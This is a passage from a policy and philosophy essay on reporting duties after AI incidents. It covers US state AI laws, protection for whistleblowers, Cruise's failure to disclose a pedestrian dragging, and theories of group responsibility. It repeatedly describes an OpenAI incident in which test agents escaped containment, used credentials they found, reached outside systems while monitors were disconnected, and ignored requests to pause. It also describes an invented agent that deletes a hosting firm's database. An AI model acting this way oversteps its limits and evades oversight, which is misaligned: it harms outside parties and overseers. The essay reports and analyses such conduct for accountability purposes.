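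An automated alert that nobody has read is probably not a discovery under SB 53, because in ordinary English a discovery requires a person to find something out. It is also hard to say that a company has "learned" a fact that only its software has recorded. On 19 July this made little difference, because staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. But an alert could go unread for a month, and under this reading the deadline would not start until someone opened it.

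American health privacy law has a better definition of discovery. When patients' records leak, it treats a hospital as having discovered the breach on the first day that anyone on its staff knew about it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The knowledge of the person who committed the breach doesn't count. Applied to AI, this rule would start the deadline when a competent employee would have read the alert.

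A company can be reasonably diligent without reading everything its tests produce. The attorneys general's letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. The same report describes earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected. Falling behind on millions of lines of logs is forgivable, but a company that disconnects its monitor should not get extra time to report what the monitor would have detected.

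A company also has to keep the evidence. The Code warns that information about the lead-up to an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time the company learns of it. This happened at OpenAI, where staff erased the agents' message board on 5 July while repairing the store. Companies that sign the Code promise to keep the relevant records for at least five years and to check outside sources, including news reports, for incidents involving their models.

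### Protection for employees who speak up

The laws also protect some employees who raise concerns, because a company is unlikely to report problems that its managers ignore. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee", someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

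In court, the employee must show that speaking up more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. This strongly protects employees who qualify, because companies rarely admit why they dismissed someone.

The legislature removed contractors from this part of the law, which protects employees only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about the monitoring of tests could qualify if safety was part of their jobs. The law's protection here does not cover an employee who takes the same concern to an outside evaluator.

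That omission may matter to Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed this autumn. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

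OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It calls this a breach of trust and says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company did not give more specific reasons.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak says he heard that he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the intrusion. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The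 letter warns that how OpenAI has talked about the dismissals may have made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

These accounts could both be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still send it a document that company policy does not allow them to share. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling some of this information, such as details of unfixed software flaws. Outsiders cannot tell whose account is closer to the truth without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policy allowed.

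Even if the researchers are right about everything, SB 53 may not help them. They would have to show that they were covered employees and that OpenAI punished them for telling someone on the law's list, which does not include METR. They would have a better claim if they had also raised their concerns with their managers. California's general whistleblower law gives broader protection to employees who report suspected violations of law, but it too mainly covers reports to authorities and people inside the company.

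Illinois may go further, because SB 315 extends the state's general Whistleblower Act to violations of the new AI law. That Act also protects some disclosures to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer. This could include an evaluator, though the awkward wording seems to require that the employer learn of the disclosure. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there have to rely on general employment law.

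California should add evaluators appointed by a developer to the list of protected recipients. Otherwise, an employee who answers an investigator's question too fully takes a personal risk and is safest saying as little as possible. With this change, the evaluator could still be required to keep trade secrets confidential, and the company could still dismiss someone who leaked material to the press.

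### The states' letter and the White House accord

On 3 August, two months before the dismissals, the 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI make sure no staff suffered for protected whistleblowing or for "reporting any unlawful or harmful activities". Unlike SB 53, the letter does not limit who may receive such a report. But it is only a demand and created no new rights for employees.

The letter's demand that OpenAI preserve evidence has more force, because a court can penalise a company that destroys documents it expects to need in a lawsuit. The attorneys general asked for everything about OpenAI's "discovery or awareness" of the intrusion, and any recommendations for more human monitoring. Those records could show whether OpenAI actually discovered the intrusion in May, June or July. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop this type of hacking test until it could show that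 it can run such tests safely.

At the federal level, companies have so far made only voluntary commitments. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before the standards are set.

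Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028. Auditors must examine a developer's internal controls, including whether it has named senior people to carry out its safety policy and given them enough power to do so. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An audit like this could have found that OpenAI's existing monitors were not running on its hacking tests before an incident occurred, whereas an incident report could have revealed this only afterwards.

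Both kinds of auditor will depend on what employees tell them. After the October dismissals, OpenAI staff will reasonably want to be told in writing which documents they may share.

### Would wider duties do more harm than good?

Broader reporting rules would have covered the intrusion, and perhaps the warnings before it. One objection is that such rules would overwhelm a small government office with trivial reports. AI agents overreach so often that requiring a report of every attempt to get around a restriction could produce thousands of reports a day.

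There are far fewer serious incidents. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had as many losses of control as OpenAI has acknowledged, 80 or so, the total would be about 500, which a competent office could read. Legislators could keep the number down by requiring an immediate report only when an agent breaks into an outside computer, takes administrator control of an internal one, or disables monitoring. Lesser events could go into the summaries of risk from internal use that large developers already have to send California, normally every three months. The Code likewise lets companies combine some similar incidents in one report, and calls for them to include patterns in their near misses.

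A more serious objection is that reporting duties discourage companies from looking for incidents. If the deadline starts at discovery, a developer that monitors its agents closely will have more to report than one that does not, and will look worse. Its lawyers may also advise staff not to write down their suspicions.

To reassure companies, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt seems justified in the United States too, because prosecutors can use a report to decide what to investigate even if it isn't an admission. Illinois developers have to send their reports to the same attorney general who can sue them, and the offices in California and New York can pass reports on.

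If discovery is defined to include what reasonable diligence would have found, a developer has much less to gain from not looking. The three state laws penalise a large developer for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself unless the company also broke its own published safety policy. This gives the developer a reason to report, as long as the penalty for silence is large enough. If the penalty is $1 million, a large developer might decide that silence would cost less than the bad publicity.

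California is unlikely to fix its definition of "critical safety incident" soon. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to several definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027, but that one is not among them. New York can act faster because the office that receives its reports has the power to write regulations requiring developers to report more.

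## How did Cruise fail to report what its staff knew?

In October 2023, a car from Cruise, a driverless-taxi company in which General Motors (GM) held about 79%, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise met a reporting deadline but left out the dragging, the worst part of the incident. More than 100 employees had received word of it before Cruise briefed its regulators the day after the incident, but nobody from Cruise raised it in any of the briefings.

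Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise (2024) published their report that January, with an analysis of the crash by the engineering firm Exponent.

### What the car did

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against a red light, and the driver fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, braked to a stop, and started moving again less than a tenth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

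Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The car's own error came afterwards. Just before the impact, its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, so the software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it pulled over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a mistake in its map prevented the software from recognising this. According to Exponent, an alert human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

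Cruise later corrected the software and recalled 950 of its driving systems. Separately, its staff failed to tell the regulators what they knew, although they had several hours to think about it.

### Who knew, and when

A contractor at the scene saw a trail of blood and took more than 100 photos and videos, which were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 am. The car's 45-second video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2:14 am, but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until it had processed the rest of the car's data, at 6:28 am.

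Meanwhile, the director of systems integrity had worked out from other data that the car had moved after the collision. At 3:45 am the director posted this in a chat channel with 77 members. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, the director replied, "I believe so."

Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 am crisis meeting, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. Together, the two meetings had 109 individual participants, plus employees in five conference rooms.

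The vice president of global government affairs was on the list for the 6:00 meeting, but said she did not know about the dragging when she briefed the Mayor's Office later that morning. The chief legal officer also said he went into a meeting with a regulator without knowing about it. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that some staff found out "on the fly", while watching the video with officials.

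### Letting the video "speak for itself"

Cruise usually played regulators a video of an incident and waited for questions. At each of its four video briefings on 3 October, the director of systems integrity played the video or tried to. Officials from several bodies attended, including the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates their use as taxis.

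| Time on 3 October | Officials | What they learned about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
| 9:05 or 10:05 am (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | Mayor's Office | The connection was poor. The mayor's adviser reportedly noticed the car move again, but nobody discussed the dragging. |
| 10:30 am | NHTSA | The video kept failing, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent a copy at 1:40 pm. |
| 11:30 am | DMV | Most of Cruise's attendees say they played the full video, with interruptions. The DMV says the footage ended at the car's first stop. |
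| About 12:30 pm, by phone | CPUC | Cruise did not mention it. The two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered to show the video. |
| 3:30 pm | City transport agency, police and fire department | The video played clearly, and officials asked about the car's second movement. |

The NHTSA meeting best shows the weakness of the practice. In notes from the preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the dragging the "Biggest issue candidly", and the team drafted an answer in case NHTSA asked about it. During the meeting, the director's home internet connection kept dropping, and the director paused the video at the moment of impact to take questions and never restarted it. The officials thanked Cruise and remarked that the video was worth a thousand words, but they had not seen the part that would have prompted them to ask about the dragging.

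Showing officials the raw footage is useful because a summary by people who have been up all night may be wrong or slanted, but it relies on the officials noticing the problem themselves. Several Cruise employees recalled that some DMV officials were too shocked by the first collision to watch the whole video, so those officials might have missed the problem even with a perfect connection.

Cruise's leaders were also preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Staff spent much of the night working out how to correct them. Quinn Emanuel thought this focus carried over into the briefings, where staff explained only who had caused the first collision.

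### How the written report left it out

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within a day, and asks on its form for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. At 11:30 am the paralegal sent a draft to the deputy general counsel, another lawyer and the communications director. One of the revisions that followed changed "launching" the pedestrian in front of the car to "deflecting" her. Nobody discussed adding the dragging, and Cruise filed the report at 2:37 pm.

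Both lawyers knew that the car had moved again, so the paralegal's ignorance does not explain the omission. After the NHTSA meeting, one of the lawyers had told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it saw the rest. Some staff told Quinn Emanuel that they thought the form covered only the collision. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "post-crash". The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system did not read the form that way, but was on holiday at the time.

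A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident, and in particular on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning only that there was no news of her condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and reported that there were no updates. Cruise's rules required a lawyer to review the report only if the paralegal decided something had changed.

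Cruise filed both reports on time or nearly so (Quinn Emanuel dates the second to 10 October and NHTSA to 11 October), so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. This is relevant to AI incident laws, which differ in how many hours they give developers to report. It would have helped more if the form had included a direct question about what the car did after the collision, and if someone who knew the answer had been required to sign it.

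### Nobody had the job of telling

Quinn Emanuel's report faults Cruise's leaders for having "no captain of the ship". More than 200 employees joined the online "war room" that night, and leaders closed it within a day. Attendance varied from one briefing to the next. The chief legal officer and the head of government affairs met the DMV's director in person, but neither had attended the preparatory meeting.

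At 12:40 pm engineers showed senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, a chart of the car's second movement. Cruise had met NHTSA and the DMV by then, but nobody phoned the agencies to make sure they knew about the movement. After the DMV suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, Vogt wrote that he was struggling with the fact that his staff had not volunteered the information.

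Someone who hears a fact in a meeting of 100 people has good reason to think that somebody else will pass it on. Cruise differed from OpenAI in July 2026, where separate teams knew different parts of the story and apparently never put them together. At Cruise, the whole story was available by early morning to the people with the authority to report it. Combining what employees knew would establish what the company knew, but it would not have led anyone to report it.

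The report due after 30 days is a limited test of this explanation, because the dragging was public by then and Cruise had little left to gain from leaving it out. GM pressed for a fuller account, the chief legal officer took charge, and the report filed on 3 November finally described how the car had pulled the woman forward, although one of the lawyers had thought this unnecessary.

### Was it deliberate concealment?

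Cruise knowingly misled journalists. Its press staff kept telling them well into the afternoon of 3 October that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian, although senior members of the team had learned hours earlier that this was untrue. One employee wrote that leaders were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". The communications chief held that Cruise had no obligation to tell the press anything, but had to tell its regulators.

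Some evidence suggests that staff wanted to withhold information from regulators too. After the NHTSA meeting, the team marked the question about the car's movement "[Not discussed]" in its notes. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that an attendee at the DMV meeting had been relieved that the regulators missed the dragging, though both seem to have heard this second-hand. One Cruise attendee agreed with the DMV's recollection that the full video was not shown, and a forensic examination of the director's computer could not determine whether it was.

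The evidence against a plan to hide the dragging is stronger. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before it filed the incomplete report. It also played the video several times for the city's transport agency, which Cruise's staff considered an adversary likely to leak to the press.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) also pointed out that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

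In November 2024 Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This is difficult to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. The difference may be partly that the charge concerned the written report, while Cruise's summary of the findings applied the conclusion about intent only to the spoken briefings. A company may also admit a charge to avoid a trial, and the announcement does not identify which employee had the intent.

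The evidence best fits staff who were willing to let regulators find out but did not want to tell them themselves. That is worse than confusion, because at least two lawyers knew what was missing, but it falls short of a plot. Giving one person the job of telling regulators is therefore only part of the remedy. The deputy general counsel had the job of approving the first written report, and it still left out what she had called the biggest issue.

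The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) explains that a company can break the commission's rules by omitting essential facts, even if it does not mean to mislead. For incident reports, this is a better rule than one that requires intent, because a regulator needs the missing facts just as much when the omission was innocent.

### What it cost

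The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, both because it considered the cars unsafe and because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise could still test cars with a person behind the wheel. The financial penalties came later:

| Authority | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CPUC settlement | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order | 26 September 2024 | $1.5 million |
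| Federal deferred prosecution agreement | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The CPUC imposed the maximum fine it could, $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). Together the three penalties come to about $2.1 million. Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman $8 million, and the CPUC rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The suspension probably hurt Cruise more than any of the fines, because it kept the company from doing business in its home city.

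Vogt resigned in November 2023, and the chief product officer and the vice president of communications also left. Nine more people left in December, including leaders from the legal, government affairs and safety teams. Quinn Emanuel counted 11 departures among people directly or indirectly involved in the briefings. Prosecutors do not seem to have charged any individual, whereas after the Tempe crash they charged only the safety driver.

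Cruise also cut 24% of its workforce on 14 December, while Quinn Emanuel was still investigating. The lawyers learned only after the cuts about two remote operators who, according to a colleague's notes, had seen the car moving after the impact. One declined an interview and the other did not reply. Some contractors who had been at the scene also could not or would not talk. Removing the people responsible may have been justified, but the wider cuts deprived the investigation of witnesses who had done nothing wrong.

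### The duties that continued

Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but do not take it to trial if the company keeps its promises. For three years, Cruise had to cooperate with government investigations, run a safety compliance programme and report on it annually. If Cruise broke these terms, prosecutors could pursue the charge.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* was more detailed. It required Cruise to submit a plan for improving its crash reports. Every 90 days, Cruise had to report how many cars it was running, how far they had driven, its software updates, known traffic violations and progress against its own safety benchmarks. It also had to meet NHTSA every quarter, with GM's representatives present. The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it by one more. Once the order expired and Cruise had paid its penalty, its current and former staff would be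 free of civil penalties over its past crash reports.

In December 2024, less than a month after the criminal settlement, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It later took full ownership of Cruise. In February 2025 Cruise laid off about half of its workforce, and the remaining staff were to move to GM.

This did not cancel the duties, because the consent order binds Cruise's parent companies and successors, and Cruise gave up any defence based on a change in its corporate structure. Without such a clause, a company could escape its obligations by merging the guilty subsidiary into the parent. But most of the duties concerned a taxi fleet that no longer existed, so quarterly reports on its mileage would not protect anyone.

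There seems to be no public account of whether GM kept filing the reports or whether the authorities released the company early. The consent order's basic term ended on 26 September 2026, while the agreement with prosecutors was due to run until November 2027. NHTSA's general reporting rule also covers driver-assistance systems, so GM still has to report certain crashes involving its own cars, but the plan for better reports covered only Cruise's reports.

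## Can a team of people and AI agents hold a duty over time?

Cruise's duties outlasted its taxi business because a regulator had written them down and made them binding on its parent companies. Few duties to repair a harm are set out in such a document, so someone has to work out who owes the repair, and whether that person or group will still exist in two years and still know about the duty. Many philosophers begin with blame, because whoever is to blame for a harm is usually the obvious one to repair it. If nobody is to blame when machines act, it may seem that nobody has to repair the harm either.

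### Can blame go missing?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which no one is to blame. On this view, people are responsible only for what they control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual establishes who has control by listing what the machine will do. The operator answers for anything on the list and the manufacturer for anything else. A learning machine changes its own rules while it runs, so nobody can write a complete list.

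Matthias gives the example of a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this. The mistake isn't a defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face a responsibility gap.

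In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. In a passage quoted in Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Sparrow objected that an officer who orders the use of such a weapon would sometimes have to answer for actions they could not control. But excusing the officer would be unfair to the people the weapon might kill. Sparrow therefore opposed using these weapons for the foreseeable future.

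Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that commanders can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm, even if they don't control its every move. Daniel Tigard denied that technology creates a special responsibility gap. He argued that responsibility is a flexible set of practices, such as demanding explanations and expecting people to change, and that these can continue when nobody deserves punishment.

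Himmelreich's reply works fairly well for AI developers. Nobody at OpenAI could have predicted that an agent would find working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, but people there chose to run the tests. List also thinks that unpredictability alone does not excuse a manufacturer. But choosing to run a test doesn't make someone fully to blame for everything that follows, and the combined faults of everyone involved can still be much smaller than the harm.

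Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that we should make up this shortfall by blaming the company. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject his reasons. Pettit thought a shortfall was always likely, because employees are often "blamelessly ignorant" of what their work adds up to. If companies were never blamed, people could organise themselves so that nobody was at fault for the harm they did together. He also argued that blaming the company would give its shareholders a reason to watch its managers more closely.

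Bhargava and Velasquez answer that a bad event doesn't come with a fixed amount of blame to assign. They are right, so a large harm is not by itself evidence of a large fault. They add that people who set up an organisation to escape blame are to blame for doing so. That covers deliberate evasion, but an AI developer can end up organised in a way that escapes blame without anyone intending it. In the three-team case, nobody planned to keep the three warnings apart. But if the company is never held responsible for the result, its managers have little reason to pay someone to read all three.

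### When a team decides against its own findings

List and Pettit give another reason, the discursive dilemma, for separating a group's decisions from its members' opinions. Suppose three reviewers at an AI developer must decide whether to halt a test. The company's rule is to halt if containment was breached and harm is likely, and otherwise to continue.

| Reviewer | "Containment was breached" | "Harm is likely" | Halt? |
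|---|---|---|---|
| Security analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network engineer | Yes | No | No |
| Model tester | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The network engineer thinks the agents got out but reached only an empty server. The model tester thinks the agents used an approved route, so there was no breach, but worries about a powerful password the agents hold. Each reviewer applies the rule correctly. Most reviewers accept each statement, yet most vote to continue.

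If the team votes only on whether to halt the test, the test continues, because two of the three reviewers oppose stopping it. If the team instead votes separately on whether there is a breach and whether to expect harm, and then applies the rule, the test stops. The worst choice is to record both findings and continue anyway. An investigator would later read that the team had found a breach, expected harm and continued, which looks reckless even though none of the reviewers had acted recklessly.

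If each reviewer were equally likely to accept or reject each statement, and all the answers were independent, the dilemma would arise in 6 of the 64 possible sets of answers, or about 9% of the time. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this kind of problem can arise under any method of combining judgements on connected questions, not just majority voting, if the method treats all members alike, handles every question by the same rule and accepts any consistent set of individual opinions. To be consistent, a group has to let its answer to one question depend on its answers to others. List notes that in extreme cases the group can end up with a view that none of its members holds.

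A developer can avoid the inconsistent record by choosing a voting method before an incident. Voting on the statements is more cautious here because the rule is to halt only when both are true. If the rule were to halt when either was true, voting on the statements could keep a test running that most reviewers wanted to stop.

### Is a company an agent in its own right?

The dilemma shows that a group's decision can differ from what most of its members want, but a group needs more than a voting rule to be an agent. List counts something as an agent if it has beliefs, goals and the ability to act on both. An AI developer seems to qualify because it publishes risk assessments, makes release plans and spends money to carry them out, even when its employees disagree about all three.

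List argues that some groups are literally agents, because economists and political scientists can't explain what companies and states do without treating them as agents. We accept that gravity is real for a similar reason. A crowd of pedestrians doesn't qualify, because treating it as an agent doesn't help explain where the pedestrians go. List also suggests that a group agent is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of computer chips.

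To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge right and wrong and respond to that judgement, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control its choice. OpenAI probably met the information condition in July 2026, because its teams together had all the facts about the agents' behaviour, even though no single person seems to have had them all.

List recommends that regulators permit powerful organisations in high-stakes settings only if they can meet these conditions. An AI system would have to meet them too, or have legal representatives who take full responsibility for it, backed where necessary by assets or insurance. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous. It also argues that responsibility can be transferred to a group only if there is already an independent case for holding the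 group responsible. This second point is a good objection to transferring blame, because signing a contract doesn't make anyone blameworthy for harm someone else caused. It is less of a problem for transferring the duty to pay, since insurers regularly agree to cover harm they did not cause.

### Objections to blaming a company

Bhargava and Velasquez raise the more basic objection that a company acts only through other agents. They argue that if the people who brought about a corporate act are to blame for it, the company has an excuse, and that if none of them is to blame, it doesn't follow that the company is. The second claim is correct, so anyone who blames a company needs evidence about the company, such as the controls it lacked. The first claim is less convincing. An engineer's careless approval doesn't make a company innocent if the company set deadlines that made careless approvals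 likely.

A company also seems to get its understanding of right and wrong from its staff. The people in its compliance department do the thinking, and without them the company would have only written rules. List replies that this doesn't matter as long as the company as a whole can respond to moral reasons. That is a reasonable answer for a company whose compliance staff can change its decisions, but a poor one for a company that ignores them.

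Companies can't feel guilty, so if blame is appropriate only for things with feelings, it makes no sense to blame a company. Collins argues in *Group Blameworthiness and Group Rights* that the best case for blaming groups casts doubt on the usual view that groups have no moral rights. Many people who would blame OpenAI would not want to owe it moral consideration.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a group to blame. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Spiegel (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's account of how people evolved to coordinate their intentions, and asks whether groups really exist. A sceptic could treat "OpenAI decided to restart the tests" as shorthand for what several people did together.

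These objections are strongest against resenting or morally condemning a company, and much weaker against the idea that a company has duties. To restore a database, a company needs people, money and a way to make decisions, but it doesn't need to feel remorse.

### Who has to put things right?

The political philosopher David Miller developed a theory of remedial duty to decide which nations should relieve suffering elsewhere. In a passage quoted by Thom Brooks, Miller calls it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could remedy it, and concludes that we must make somebody responsible for relieving it. He considers six kinds of connection between the responsible party and the victim. These connections are easy to apply to the invented case, in which an agent deleted a hosting firm's database.

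| Connection | Who has it in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Causing the harm | The agent, the three employees, whoever forgot to cancel the old account, and the developer that ran the test |
| Responsibility for the outcome (making a choice whose results one can fairly be expected to bear, even without fault) | The developer, which chose to run forty agents |
| Moral responsibility, or blame | Possibly nobody |
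| Benefit | The developer, which saved a day by sharing a password |
| Capacity to help | The hosting firm if it has a backup, and the developer, which has the logs and the money |
| Community, or an existing tie | The developer, as a former business partner |

The developer has almost every connection even if nobody is to blame, so it can still have a remedial duty. Miller doesn't give the connections a fixed ranking, which makes the theory vague when they point to different people, but the parts of a remedial duty can have different grounds. Stopping the agent should fall to whoever can do it fastest, which is Sunday's on-call worker. Paying for the lost orders should not depend on who happens to be at work, and the developer's choice to run the test is a better reason to make it pay.

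### The company, the incident team and the crowd

Miller's theory helps to choose between possible holders of a duty, but a group may not be able to hold one at all. Stephanie Collins argues that only groups with a decision procedure can have duties of their own. Collins's *Precis of Group Duties* divides groups into collectives, coalitions and combinations. A collective, such as a university, has a decision procedure that can take moral considerations into account. The members of a coalition, such as liberals, share a goal but have no such procedure. A combination, such as humankind, is any other collection of agents.

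Collins's main argument is that groups that are not agents cannot bear duties, because bearing a duty requires the ability to make decisions, which these groups lack. She bases this requirement on a claim about moral worth. Something that fulfils a duty earns credit for acting for the right reason, and she holds that acting for the right reason involves making a decision. A tree that falls across a road and stops a runaway lorry has not fulfilled a duty, because it made no decision.

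An AI developer is clearly a collective, because a board, executives and managers make decisions on its behalf. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) gives similar reasons for thinking that states can bear duties. The developer can owe the hosting firm an explanation, an apology and $2 million.

The incident team that meets on Sunday morning can be a collective too. Collins thinks a collective can last from a few minutes to a few centuries, and that one person can make all its decisions. The team can therefore have its own duty to cut off the agents. But it has no budget to compensate anyone, and if it lacks the authority to stop a test, its duty is only to find someone who does. It also dissolves when the immediate problem is over. OpenAI's response, which began on 5 July, ended with a rebuilt package store, and nobody seems to have had the job of finding out why the agents had been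 cooperating.

The loosest group that might hold a duty is everyone who contributed to the harm, both staff and agents. The three employees in the invented case shared an employer but not a plan for the test, and two of them may never have met. Considered apart from the company, they are only a combination. On Collins's account, a combination has no duty of its own, but each member may have a duty to respond to the others so that the right thing happens.

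The agents on OpenAI's message board were closer to a collective. According to OpenAI, one agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited the others to give "CONSENT or VETO", and another agent refused. But in one post, an agent complained that others had ignored requests to pause. The agents had parts of a decision procedure but no rule that bound them all, so they were at most a coalition.

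In *Group duties without decision-making procedures*, Björnsson thinks Collins's requirement is too strict. When a swimmer needs rescuing, strangers on a beach may form a human chain without agreeing on how to make decisions. One starts towards the swimmer, others follow, and everyone adjusts to their neighbours. It seems natural that the group had a duty to save the swimmer and deserves praise for it. Björnsson suggests that a group like this can have a duty that derives from its members' duties.

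Björnsson may well be right about the strangers on the beach, and the first hour of an incident can be much like their rescue. Anyone who notices what the agents are doing should help to stop them, whether or not a team exists. But the strangers can go home once the swimmer is safe, while a developer may have to keep logs for five years, answer a regulator's questions and pay a settlement in instalments. A group can't be relied on to do that unless it has a way to replace members who leave.

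### How a duty moves from one person to another

An employee who finds a problem usually can't fix it alone. In *The Transfer of Duties*, Collins and Lawford-Smith (2016) explain how such a person can hand a duty to a group. The person must do what they reasonably can to ensure that a capable group exists. They must also want the group to act on their behalf, tell it so, and take reasonable steps to form a justified belief that it will act. The group then has a new duty with the same purpose but different content, because a company can do things that an employee can't.

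Suppose a member of the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in late May had posted a warning in a busy chat channel and gone back to work. The employee would have told the company about the problem, but could not reasonably have believed that anyone would act unless somebody was in charge of the channel, so the duty would not have passed to anyone else. It would have passed if a named person had replied and accepted the problem.

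Someone who meets all four conditions has done their duty even if the group then does nothing, but they acquire a new duty if they later discover that failure. This is roughly the position of the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about the monitoring of tests and reportedly saw no extra security measures follow. Collins and Lawford-Smith limit such duties to actions that don't burden people unreasonably, and the burden may look heavier to employees who have since watched OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers.

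When a group takes on a duty, it gives its members roles. Members have to use those roles to help the group succeed, which can mean doing more than following instructions. If the engineer assigned to restore the hosting firm's database falls ill, a colleague who knows this may have to remind the manager or do the work, even though the work wasn't assigned to them.

A group that causes harm can also acquire a duty to remedy it without anyone transferring that duty to the group. This explains why an engineer who joins the developer in September can have duties arising from an accident in July. The engineer isn't to blame for the accident, but has accepted a role in a company that still has to remedy the harm. Someone who doubts that groups can be agents can accept most of this by treating the company's duty as a series of duties attached to jobs.

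Groups can hire outsiders to perform many of their duties, but not all. Collins and Lawford-Smith give the example of Australia's duty to apologise for forcibly removing Aboriginal children from their families. A contractor could not have done this; a suitably senior representative had to apologise on the state's instructions, as the prime minister did in February 2008. Similarly, the developer could hire a data-recovery firm to rebuild the database. But an apology would be worth nothing to the hosting firm if an AI agent wrote and sent it without anyone at the developer deciding to apologise.

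### Is an AI agent a member or a tool?

If AI agents can be members of a company, they might bear part of its duties. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox expects companies to become mixed groups, with AI agents in jobs such as engineer, manager and quality inspector. Storrs-Fox argues that a mixed group is to blame for an action only if it could have applied its understanding of morality to that action. Current AI systems arguably lack this understanding, so people have to be in the right roles. A company that removes them from those roles may no longer be something we can blame for what it does.

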